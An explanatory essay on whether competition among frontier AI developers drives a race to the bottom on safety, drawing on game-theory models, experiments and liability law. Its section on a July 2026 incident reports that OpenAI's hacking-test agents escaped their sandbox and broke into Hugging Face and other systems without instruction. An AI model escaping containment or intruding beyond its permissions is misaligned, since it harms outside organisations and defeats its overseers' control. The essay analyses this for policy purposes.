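# How closely the frontier AI industry matches the conditions for a race to the bottom

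## When does competition lead companies to neglect safety?

In a race to the bottom, each competitor puts less effort into safety because its rivals might do the same, which leaves them all worse off than if none had. The phrase comes from arguments about American states, which from the late nineteenth century competed for corporations by loosening their company law. Writers have since applied it to taxes, labour standards and pollution rules, and more recently to artificial intelligence, where the worry is that companies building more and more capable systems will skimp on testing and safeguards to avoid falling behind.

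Most competition doesn't lead companies to neglect safety. It tends to give buyers better and cheaper goods, and often safer ones, since few people would pay much for a car without working brakes. Even competition that hurts every company involved can be good for everyone else. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a price war. The companies would all earn more if none of them cut prices, but customers gain when they do, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing not to. In a race to the bottom on safety, competition also leaves all the companies worse off, but the public loses too.

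Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a handful of organisations build the most powerful systems, according to Epoch AI's dataset *Leading AI companies*. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, though a portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) would not say that Musk or Meta had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. In China, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba among the most notable. All these companies mainly sell the use of their models. Consumers subscribe to an app, and businesses pay a subscription or a metered fee per token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Some developers also earn money indirectly, through cloud computing or advertising. Chinese developers have less capital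 and, as Fortune (2026) reported, rely more on low costs and on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### An example with two companies

In a simple example, two companies, A and B, are developing similar models. Each can be careful, which means testing its model thoroughly and delaying or dropping it if it fails, or hasty. Being careful slows a company down because safety and speed require the same resources. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a developer's computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and chips in use for one of these are unavailable for the others. The table shows each company's payoff in arbitrary units, with company A's first.

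| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is hasty | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from being careful and 4 from being hasty, because the hasty company reaches the market first and takes some of the other's customers. If B is hasty, A gets 0 from being careful and 1 from being hasty. A therefore gets one point more from haste whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both companies choose haste and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company is reckless by temperament or wrong about the facts, and each would sign a binding promise to be careful if the other signed too.

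The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a developer that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

### Why markets usually reward safety

Drug companies also gain from being early, but they don't race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, think the most likely reason is that a drug company already pays for much of the harm its failures do. Informed buyers avoid a dangerous product or pay less for it. The maker's reputation suffers, people who were hurt can sue, and a regulator can fine the company or keep the product off the market. Where these pressures work, a company that rushes no longer gets the payoff of 4.

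These incentives for safety can all fail, and according to the paper, they were likely to be weaker for AI than in other industries. Buyers need to know how safe a product is before they can reward safety. Passengers can't judge aviation software for themselves, and large neural networks are even harder to judge because specialists struggle to explain their decisions. Buyers could wait to see which products cause accidents, but that works poorly if an accident might be catastrophic or irreversible. The developer may not know how safe its product is either, in which case it can spend too little on safety without meaning to. Reputation depends on the same information, because a company's reputation suffers only from failures that people notice and can trace back to it.

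Liability has a different weakness, in that it cannot always make companies pay for the harm they cause. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Damage to people other than a product's maker and buyers is called external harm when the maker does not pay for it. A court can make the company pay for some of this harm. But it is hard to hold any single company liable for something as diffuse as a loss of trust in online information, and no court can collect more than a company and its insurers have. A company therefore has no more financial reason to prevent a disaster ten times larger than its total worth than to prevent one that would just bankrupt it.

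Regulation is the remaining option, but regulators would need a detailed understanding of a technology that changes quickly. Developers can also relocate, which tempts countries to compete by regulating lightly. The 2019 paper found little regulation aimed at AI and warned that badly designed rules can increase the danger.

This analysis assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues made that assumption to study a bad case, and said they did not find it plausible as a description. At least one developer's legal form gives it a different duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned share sale, describes a public benefit corporation that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. That duty does not require the company to slow down, though,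 and the numbers in the table still apply to a company that means well.

### What makes cooperation more likely

In Askell and colleagues' usage, companies "cooperate" when each keeps up an acceptable level of safety work in the expectation that the others will too. They go on competing in everything else. Let *p* be the probability that A gives to B being careful. It makes sense for A to be careful if

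3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) > 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*).

The left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1, so the condition never holds with these payoffs, even if A is certain that B will behave well. For it to hold, the payoffs have to change. The paper lists five factors that favour cooperation, each corresponding to one term in the inequality.

High trust means a larger *p*, and companies can build it by being open about what they spend on safety or by working jointly on tests. Shared upside means a larger 3, a bigger gain when everyone is careful. Low exposure means a higher 0, because a company loses less by being careful alone. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper, illustrates this with the European rule that made electronics makers give up lead solder. A manufacturer that ignored the rule could not sell in Europe,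 so it posed little threat to those that complied. Low advantage means a smaller 4, because a company gains less by being hasty while others are careful. A maker of USB connectors, for example, gains nothing by departing from the standard, since its plugs would not fit. Shared downside means a smaller 1, a worse result for everyone when everyone is hasty. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the standing of the whole American nuclear industry, the operators set up and funded their own body to inspect plants. It has a better reputation than the chemical industry's equivalent, possibly because it is backed by a government regulator that can punish operators.

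These factors affect one another. Suppose fines or lost customers cut the payoff for rushing against a careful rival from 4 to 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. Being careful is then the better choice whenever *p* is above one half, so a company's decision now depends on how much it trusts its rival, which made no difference before. Trust and suspicion also reinforce themselves, since a company that sees its rival growing suspicious has reason to grow suspicious too.

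The table shows a single interaction, which makes things look worse than they are. Real developers release model after model, so each can respond next time if a rival rushes, or build a reputation for keeping its word. Askell and colleagues accept that one-shot examples tend to be pessimistic for this reason.

### Six conditions

This argument implies most of the conditions that make a race to the bottom likely. Liability, reputation and informed buying stop working when harm falls on third parties and nobody outside a company can check its safety. A concentrated prize is the opposite of low advantage, where the prize is the extra gain a developer gets from reaching a capability before its rivals rather than with them. Hostility raises exposure, because losing to an enemy is worse than losing to a respected competitor. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman represents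 this hostility as enmity, a number from 0 to 1.

The number of rivals matters partly because it affects trust, but the clearest argument that it matters comes from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In the paper's model, as the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) summarises it, each firm moves resources from safety to speed as more firms enter. Thin margins also belong among the conditions, although Askell and colleagues don't list them, because a company's exposure depends on its financial slack, the money it can spend or forgo without endangering its survival or its place in the market.

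In the two-company example the conditions work as follows.

1. External harm leaves haste with its full 4 and 1, whereas a company that had to pay 2 points for the damage would get 2 and −1 and would do better to be careful in both cases.
2. When buyers cannot check safety, they cannot favour the careful company, so nothing lifts its 0 or cuts its hasty rival's 4.
3. A concentrated prize pushes the 4 further above the 3, because more of the market goes to whoever arrives first.
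4. With many rivals, a careful company gets its 3 only if all the others are careful too, and each newcomer makes that less likely.
5. Hostility drags the careful company's 0 below zero, because it counts the rival's success as a loss of its own.
6. Thin margins do the same to the 0 by another route, since a company without reserves may not survive one lost round.

### Why a count of conditions is not enough

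All six conditions are matters of degree. A developer may pay for some of the harm it does, and outsiders may be able to check some kinds of safety but not others. Developers can also take more or less care, though the table shows only two levels. The conditions affect one another, and other forces can offset them, so an industry that meets five of them could behave better than one that meets two.

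The most important of these other forces is shared hazard, the risk of a disaster that would hurt every developer, whichever one caused it. Suppose each company's haste adds a risk that takes *h* points from both companies. A hasty company facing a careful one now gets 4 − *h*, the careful one gets −*h*, and two hasty companies get 1 − 2*h* each. Haste is still the better choice for each company as long as *h* is below 1. At 0.8, both choose it and end up at −0.6, because being careful alone would have left them at −0.8. Similarly, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' fuller model, all firms race when there are more than a critical number of them, even though each expects to lose by it, because a disaster would hit them whether they took part or not.

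Once *h* passes 1, a company does better by being careful whatever its rival does, and the race stops without any change in trust or goodwill. A bigger prize raises that threshold. If the hasty winner gets 6 instead of 4, *h* has to pass 3 before a company would rather match a careful rival than beat it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome. In a middle range, either racing or restraint can be stable, and at high risk only restraint is. Restraint becomes harder to sustain if the firms can hide new capabilities for a while.

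The effect of extra resources on safety also depends on the number of firms. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, richer firms always reach AGI sooner. Extra resources can reduce the danger when there are few firms, but they increase it above the critical number. Competition can even make companies too slow to release their systems. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that if two companies' systems share the same flaws and testing before release reveals little, each may wait for the other's release to expose the flaws, even when the two would earn more in total if both went ahead.

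The effect of competition also depends on the kind of harm. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. For these errors, competition among the businesses that use an AI model generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The developer that supplies the AI model may still spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. Tsoy does not model catastrophes, and a business has much less reason to pay for protection against those, since most of the victims would not be its customers.

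## Do these conditions produce corner-cutting in models and experiments?

The two-company example allows only two levels of care, and its payoffs are set so that rushing is the better choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a more general model, in which any number of teams race to build the first powerful AI and each can choose any level of care.

### The 2013 model

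Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' safety levels don't affect the outcome because those teams never finish.

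A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

μ sets how much ability counts compared with risk-taking. When μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains an advantage equal to the gap in ability between the weakest and strongest possible teams. When μ is 10, the advantage is only a tenth of that gap.

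In the simplest version of the model, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

Suppose all the teams have settled on the same *s*, so that each wins with probability 1/*n*, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made its AI more dangerous for nothing. That costs it ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

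*se*/μ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least as large as *en*, a team doesn't benefit from cutting safety even when it starts from full safety, so every team chooses *s* = 1. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). Extra teams raise this risk because a team with more rivals is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety, while the gain from cutting stays the same.

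With μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 eliminates the risk for two teams but only lowers it to 60% for five.

This is a race to the bottom in the full sense, because the teams do worse by their own standards. When two teams race with an enmity of 1, each ends up with a 25% chance of having a working AI of its own, compared with 50% if both had kept to full safety.

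### What the teams know about each other

If every team can see every other team's capability, a runner-up that trails the leader by a gap Δ can still win by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is worthwhile only when *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at that level. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead keeps a safety level of only 0.1.

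When μ is 1, the average gap between the top two teams is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. At an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is therefore 67% with two teams and 83% with five, higher than when no team had any information. The table gives the risk for all three states of knowledge, again with μ = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
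|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because cutting safety then usually doesn't change whether a team wins. A team that can see its rivals' capability knows when cutting safety will decide the race, and a leader with a rival close behind knows how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks with safety to compensate. Frontier developers probably fall between the last two rows, since they can test each other's released models but not the ones still in development.

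In the same formulas, the risk depends heavily on μ. If μ is 2 instead of 1 and nobody's capability is known, two teams with an enmity of 1 face no risk, although five still face a risk of 60%. Armstrong and colleagues do not estimate μ or *e* for any real industry, so their percentages show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk but are not forecasts.

### How much the result owes to its assumptions

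In the 2013 model, the first developer to finish wins everything, however small its lead. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post written partly with Nuño Sempere, argues that this feature is why such models produce a race. If two developers spend almost the same on capability, the one just behind can move a tiny part of its budget from safety to capability, which hardly changes its chance of causing a disaster but turns certain defeat into certain victory. Its rival then does the same. Real developers can't guarantee victory with such a small shift, and a shift that only slightly improves their odds is much less tempting.

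A comment under the post suggests that ignorance makes the teams safer because it makes a small lead less sure to decide the outcome. In real races a small lead is already less decisive, since nobody is sure who will win and a company that comes second can still earn a lot, so it probably does little harm for developers to learn more about one another. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches a similar result with a formal model of competing states. The model varies how decisive the race is, meaning how far a small lead in performance improves the chance of victory. Learning about each other's capabilities makes states compete less if they are far apart and more if they are close. In the model, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races. The 2013 model with public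 capabilities is the extreme case of a decisive race, so its warning about openness probably doesn't apply to an industry in which several companies sell competing AI models.

Income earned during the race also changes the problem. Another commenter on the post thinks most of the bad incentives come from the rewards for having a slightly better AI now, because a company that shows nothing profitable can't build a large research team. *To regulate or not* (2019), which The Anh Han of Teesside University co-wrote, models a race in which teams earn money every round from intermediate products, in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions may be caught and earn nothing from that round.

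The teams in the 2013 model also choose a safety level once and keep it. A real developer could slow down if it began to find its own AI models alarming, and its rivals could respond, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can.

Real competitors also aren't identical. In the 2013 model, every team draws its capability from the same range and feels the same enmity. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops that assumption for states racing to deploy a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the technology before it is safe unless it catches up with the leader. So a weak competitor far behind may add less danger than the 2013 formula implies.

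The assumption that a team can gain speed only by giving up safety is a strong one too. Real developers can also gain speed by raising money, buying chips and hiring people, though they still have to split these resources between speed and safety, like the firms that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model. Some safety work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, also improves the product. Anything that makes ability count for more than corner-cutting acts like a higher μ, and once μ reaches *en*, the teams in the simplest version stop cutting corners altogether.

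### Developers that fear disaster more than defeat

A developer might reasonably prefer to lose the race than to win it with a dangerous system. The 2018 post works out when that preference leads to caution, in a version where effort changes the odds of winning smoothly. In the notation of the 2013 model, let *s*₁ be the chance that a developer's own AI works and *s*₂ the chance that its rival's does. The developer gains by moving resources from safety to capability only if

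(percentage fall in *s*₁) / (percentage rise in its chance of winning) < 1 − (1 − *e*)*s*₂/*s*₁.

For two equally careful developers with an enmity of 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.4. Either developer should then take a step that raises its chance of winning by a tenth, from 50% to 55%, only if the step lowers the chance that its AI works by less than 4%. If that chance starts at 80%, it must stay above 76.8%. A developer that thinks disaster is far worse than defeat has an enmity close to 0 and would accept almost no loss of safety. If its rival is more careful, it may do best to slow down. For example, with an enmity of 0.1, a developer whose AI has an 80% chance of working should put more into safety if its rival's AI has a 90% chance.

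The answer changes if the rival is reckless. In an example that the post sets up and a commenter corrects, a developer has no enmity toward a less careful competitor, but can raise its chance of winning to one half by lowering its safety to the competitor's level. It should start cutting safety if its chance of winning is below one in four, no matter how reckless the rival is. So distrust can draw a developer into a race even without enmity.

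Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that fear of a shared disaster doesn't restrain anyone once a race is under way. In this model, each of two players decides when to deploy an AI. A player that waits is still exposed to the other's failure, so the harm from a disaster counts equally against deploying and waiting, and cancels out. A bigger potential disaster therefore doesn't deter deployment, and it even widens the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss. Tan proposes making whoever deploys liable for the damage or sharing the winnings with the loser.

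Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Tan, they find that two players can sustain cooperation when the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan says the results differ because their players choose before the race begins, while Tan's players take the rival's acceleration as given. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also allows for the harm from losing control to outweigh the benefits of winning, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

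The dispute is over whether one developer's restraint lowers the total risk. It does if the rival is careful or slows down in response, but not if the rival will deploy a dangerous system regardless. Tan's result also depends on the second-place player getting roughly nothing even when the winner's AI works, which amounts to an enmity of about 1. The result fits states that fear conquest better than a company that would still have customers if it came second.

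### An experiment with human players

These results all concern ideally rational players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online panel, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

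In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Players also earned experimental currency each round, worth £2 per 100 units. The table shows these earnings, with the player's own first.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

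The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round it had a 20% chance of ending, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player that had gone further won a prize of 100 units, and the two players split it if they were level. But a player that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. At the 60% maximum, for example, a winner that had played Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything.

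Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect slightly more, 61, at the lowest maximum risk, and only 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. But half a step was enough to win, so a player could beat an opponent who always chose Safe by choosing Unsafe just once, at very little risk. As in the 2013 model, a small lead decided who won the prize, which was worth many times what a player earned in an average round.

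Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. They were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. Each person's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict who chose Unsafe.

The main findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned. The best predictor of a player's next move was the rival's last move. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. That difference would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

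The evidence on falling behind is weaker, even though it comes first in the paper's title. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, and being behind raised them. This effect was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis left out each player's opening move. For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the effect was slightly reversed. In the preregistered type of statistical model, the effects of the rival's last move and of race position both narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level.

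Reciprocity is still a plausible explanation, since people in other repeated games often copy their opponent's last move. But everyone in this experiment had a rival, and only the size of the risk varied. Without a group that played alone, the study can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher earnings that Unsafe always brought.

### Language models in the same race

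In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models, several of them small, cheap versions. Each model played against itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Human players averaged 56%, and Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

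The models also differed in what influenced their choices. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas how often GPT-5-nano played Unsafe barely changed. The rival's last move was the best predictor of Unsafe play for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it had almost no predictive value for GPT-5-nano.

Changing a few words in the prompt could affect the models' choices more than changing the structure of the race. When the researchers described the executive a model was playing as the most risk-seeking of six types instead of the most cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Unsafe play showed no steady trend as the number of players increased. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano did so between 84% and 87%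 of the time. These comparisons are rough because the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

It is also unclear whether every model understood the game. The researchers questioned one small model outside the group of seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would affect the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The stronger models may well do better, but the researchers didn't give them the same test. These results are evidence of how particular models respond to particular prompts, and very weak evidence of how companies behave.

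### From players to companies

Games like these are good for testing a mechanism in isolation. The human experiment gives some support to the idea that one competitor's carelessness spreads to others, and that people will take large risks for a prize that only one of them can win outright. It can't show how often that happens in the AI industry, because the researchers set the payoffs so that the unsafe option earned more in every round. How much a real developer would gain from a month less of testing is unknown and may differ from one model release to the next.

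The experiment also left out much of what could keep companies from cutting corners. The players were strangers who could not talk, sign an agreement, call in an inspector or build a reputation that outlasted the game. They were playing for a bonus of at most £5, and a company's board might be more careful when it could lose the whole business.

Other omissions make the game look safer than the industry. Players saw every move their rival made, whereas a company may not know how careful its competitors are. A setback hurt only the player that suffered it, and a player that finished behind faced no risk, however recklessly it had played. A real disaster could hurt the losers of the race along with the winner, as in the 2013 model. It could also hurt people outside the race, whose losses neither the model nor the experiments include.

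## Who would bear the cost of an AI disaster?

An AI system can harm its developer's customers, outsiders who never dealt with the company, or so many people that the company itself fails. The developer's potential losses differ in each case, and so does its financial incentive to be careful.

A developer that harms its customers loses sales, and the customers can sue. By November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot, ChatGPT, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT hurts children, gives adults dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves. They also allege that it coaches people to hurt or kill others, who may never have used it.

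A developer bears none of the harm it does to third parties unless someone makes it pay, because bystanders are not customers who can leave. If a disaster ruins the developer, it bears part of the loss itself, because it loses all its future profits.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a supposedly isolated test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit that November. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

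Hugging Face had no part in the test but had to clean up after it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public downloads, and was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer's or partner's data. Its staff worked around the clock to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials, and it brought in outside forensic specialists. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. This takes each user a few minutes, which adds up across a large site but gives no single user a reason to sue.

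Other organisations suffered too. Modal Labs, another technology company, said that OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) lists a May attack on RubyGems, a library of shared code, and attacks on Australian government websites. California alleges that the agents also got into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

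The visible costs to OpenAI were modest at first. It hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and worked with two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, on an independent assessment of the agents' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face asked for full records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July.

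Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told CNN a few days later that the two companies were having "good conversations". Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought Delangue was hinting that Hugging Face was too small to fight a frontier developer in court. If so, the victim with perhaps the clearest claim could not easily pursue it. Delangue also called OpenAI a good partner, and a company that works with the large developers has another reason to settle quietly. OpenAI would still pay something in a private settlement, but the amount would depend on bargaining power as well as the harm.

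### Making a developer pay

Two lawsuits have followed, neither from Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, sued in September. It wants a court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, and Constantin notes that it does not seek damages. The group argues that it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

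The group relies partly on AB 316, a California law that bars a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Without that rule, a developer could try to escape liability by citing the autonomy that made its agents dangerous. But someone who sues for negligence must still show that the company was careless and that its carelessness led to the harm, which can be hard for an outsider who knows little about how the company ran its tests.

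In California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta goes further, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of escape. The state also argues that people and organisations with computers on the internet shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments, which is in effect a complaint about external harm.

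Bonta is suing partly under the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, impose civil penalties and take away any profits from the practices the state considers unsafe. According to Boone, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident.

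Neither lawsuit is likely to compensate Hugging Face. But OpenAI's incentives depend much more on how much it pays than on who gets the money. A fine equal to the harm would discourage carelessness just as much as damages would. The profits OpenAI gives up and the penalties it pays could even exceed Hugging Face's losses, which may be useful if a similar break-in could be far worse.

Constantin cites a CNBC report that the September suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. Both suits were undecided in early December, so OpenAI's competitors couldn't yet tell what a similar incident would cost them.

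Some members of Congress want to settle the question by law. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bill aims to help people harmed by AI systems claim damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

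The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from December that proposes a federal regulator, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This clause fits the Hugging Face case closely, since the agents attacked an outsider and nobody at OpenAI intended it. But neither draft is law, so a developer deciding today how much to spend on containment has to guess whether anything like them will pass.

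### How much a company can lose

Even a court that wanted to make a developer pay for everything would run into limited liability. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but victims cannot claim the shareholders' homes or savings. Suppose a disaster does damage *H*, the company is worth *W* afterwards, and *q* is the probability that courts make it pay. Leaving insurance aside, its expected payment is

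*q* × (the smaller of *H* and *W*).

For a start-up worth $1 billion, *W* would be smaller than the damage from any large disaster. Some frontier developers are far bigger. Alphabet, which owns Google, is worth well over $1 trillion. A company still worth $1 trillion after a disaster could pay for $300 billion of damage in full. That would cost its shareholders 30% of the company's remaining value, so they would have a strong reason to want careful testing beforehand.

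That holds only if the company expects to pay. If it puts *q* at one in ten, its expected payment falls from $300 billion to $30 billion, and nine tenths of the harm is external again. For damage in the hundreds of billions, doubts about the courts weaken a trillion-dollar company's incentives more than limited liability does. In the Hugging Face case, ability to pay was hardly the obstacle, since $100 million is 0.01% of a trillion dollars.

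A high valuation is also a less reliable source of compensation than it looks. It reflects the profits investors expect, and a company can turn it into cash only by borrowing or by selling assets or new shares. A serious AI disaster would lower those expectations just when the victims needed the money. If governments responded by shutting down AI services, Google would still have its advertising business, but the value of a developer that sold only AI might fall from $1 trillion to $200 billion. If the disaster had caused $300 billion in damage, the victims would then be at least $100 billion short.

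Corporate structure can also reduce the money available to compensate victims, because a parent company doesn't normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts. California has sued both OpenAI's operating company and the non-profit foundation that controls it.

A court could not collect enough from even the richest developer to cover the damage from the largest AI disasters. American agencies value a life at somewhat more than $10 million when they weigh a rule's costs and benefits. At that rate, a million deaths would come to more than $10 trillion.

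### What insurers will cover

Insurance can add to the money available for victims, and insurers that charge careless companies more give those companies a reason to improve before anything goes wrong. In 2026, however, insurers were moving to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

In January the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the insurance industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional forms. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and finished work. The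 insurer Berkley has its own "absolute" exclusion, which removes cover for almost any use or development of AI from policies that protect directors and professionals.

Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these forms. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal in July, expected some version to spread quickly through most kinds of policy. But McMullin also thought some insurers might hesitate, because a policy without AI cover is less attractive to a business that uses AI everywhere, and because they may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Older policies may cover AI losses because nobody thought to exclude them. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, argues that cyber or property policies may even cover some business interruptions that involve AI.

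Fenwick, another law firm, compares this with the history of cyber insurance. Ordinary policies at first covered hacking by default, then insurers excluded it, and later they sold coverage for it separately. If AI follows the same path, the exclusions may give way to policies priced for AI risk.

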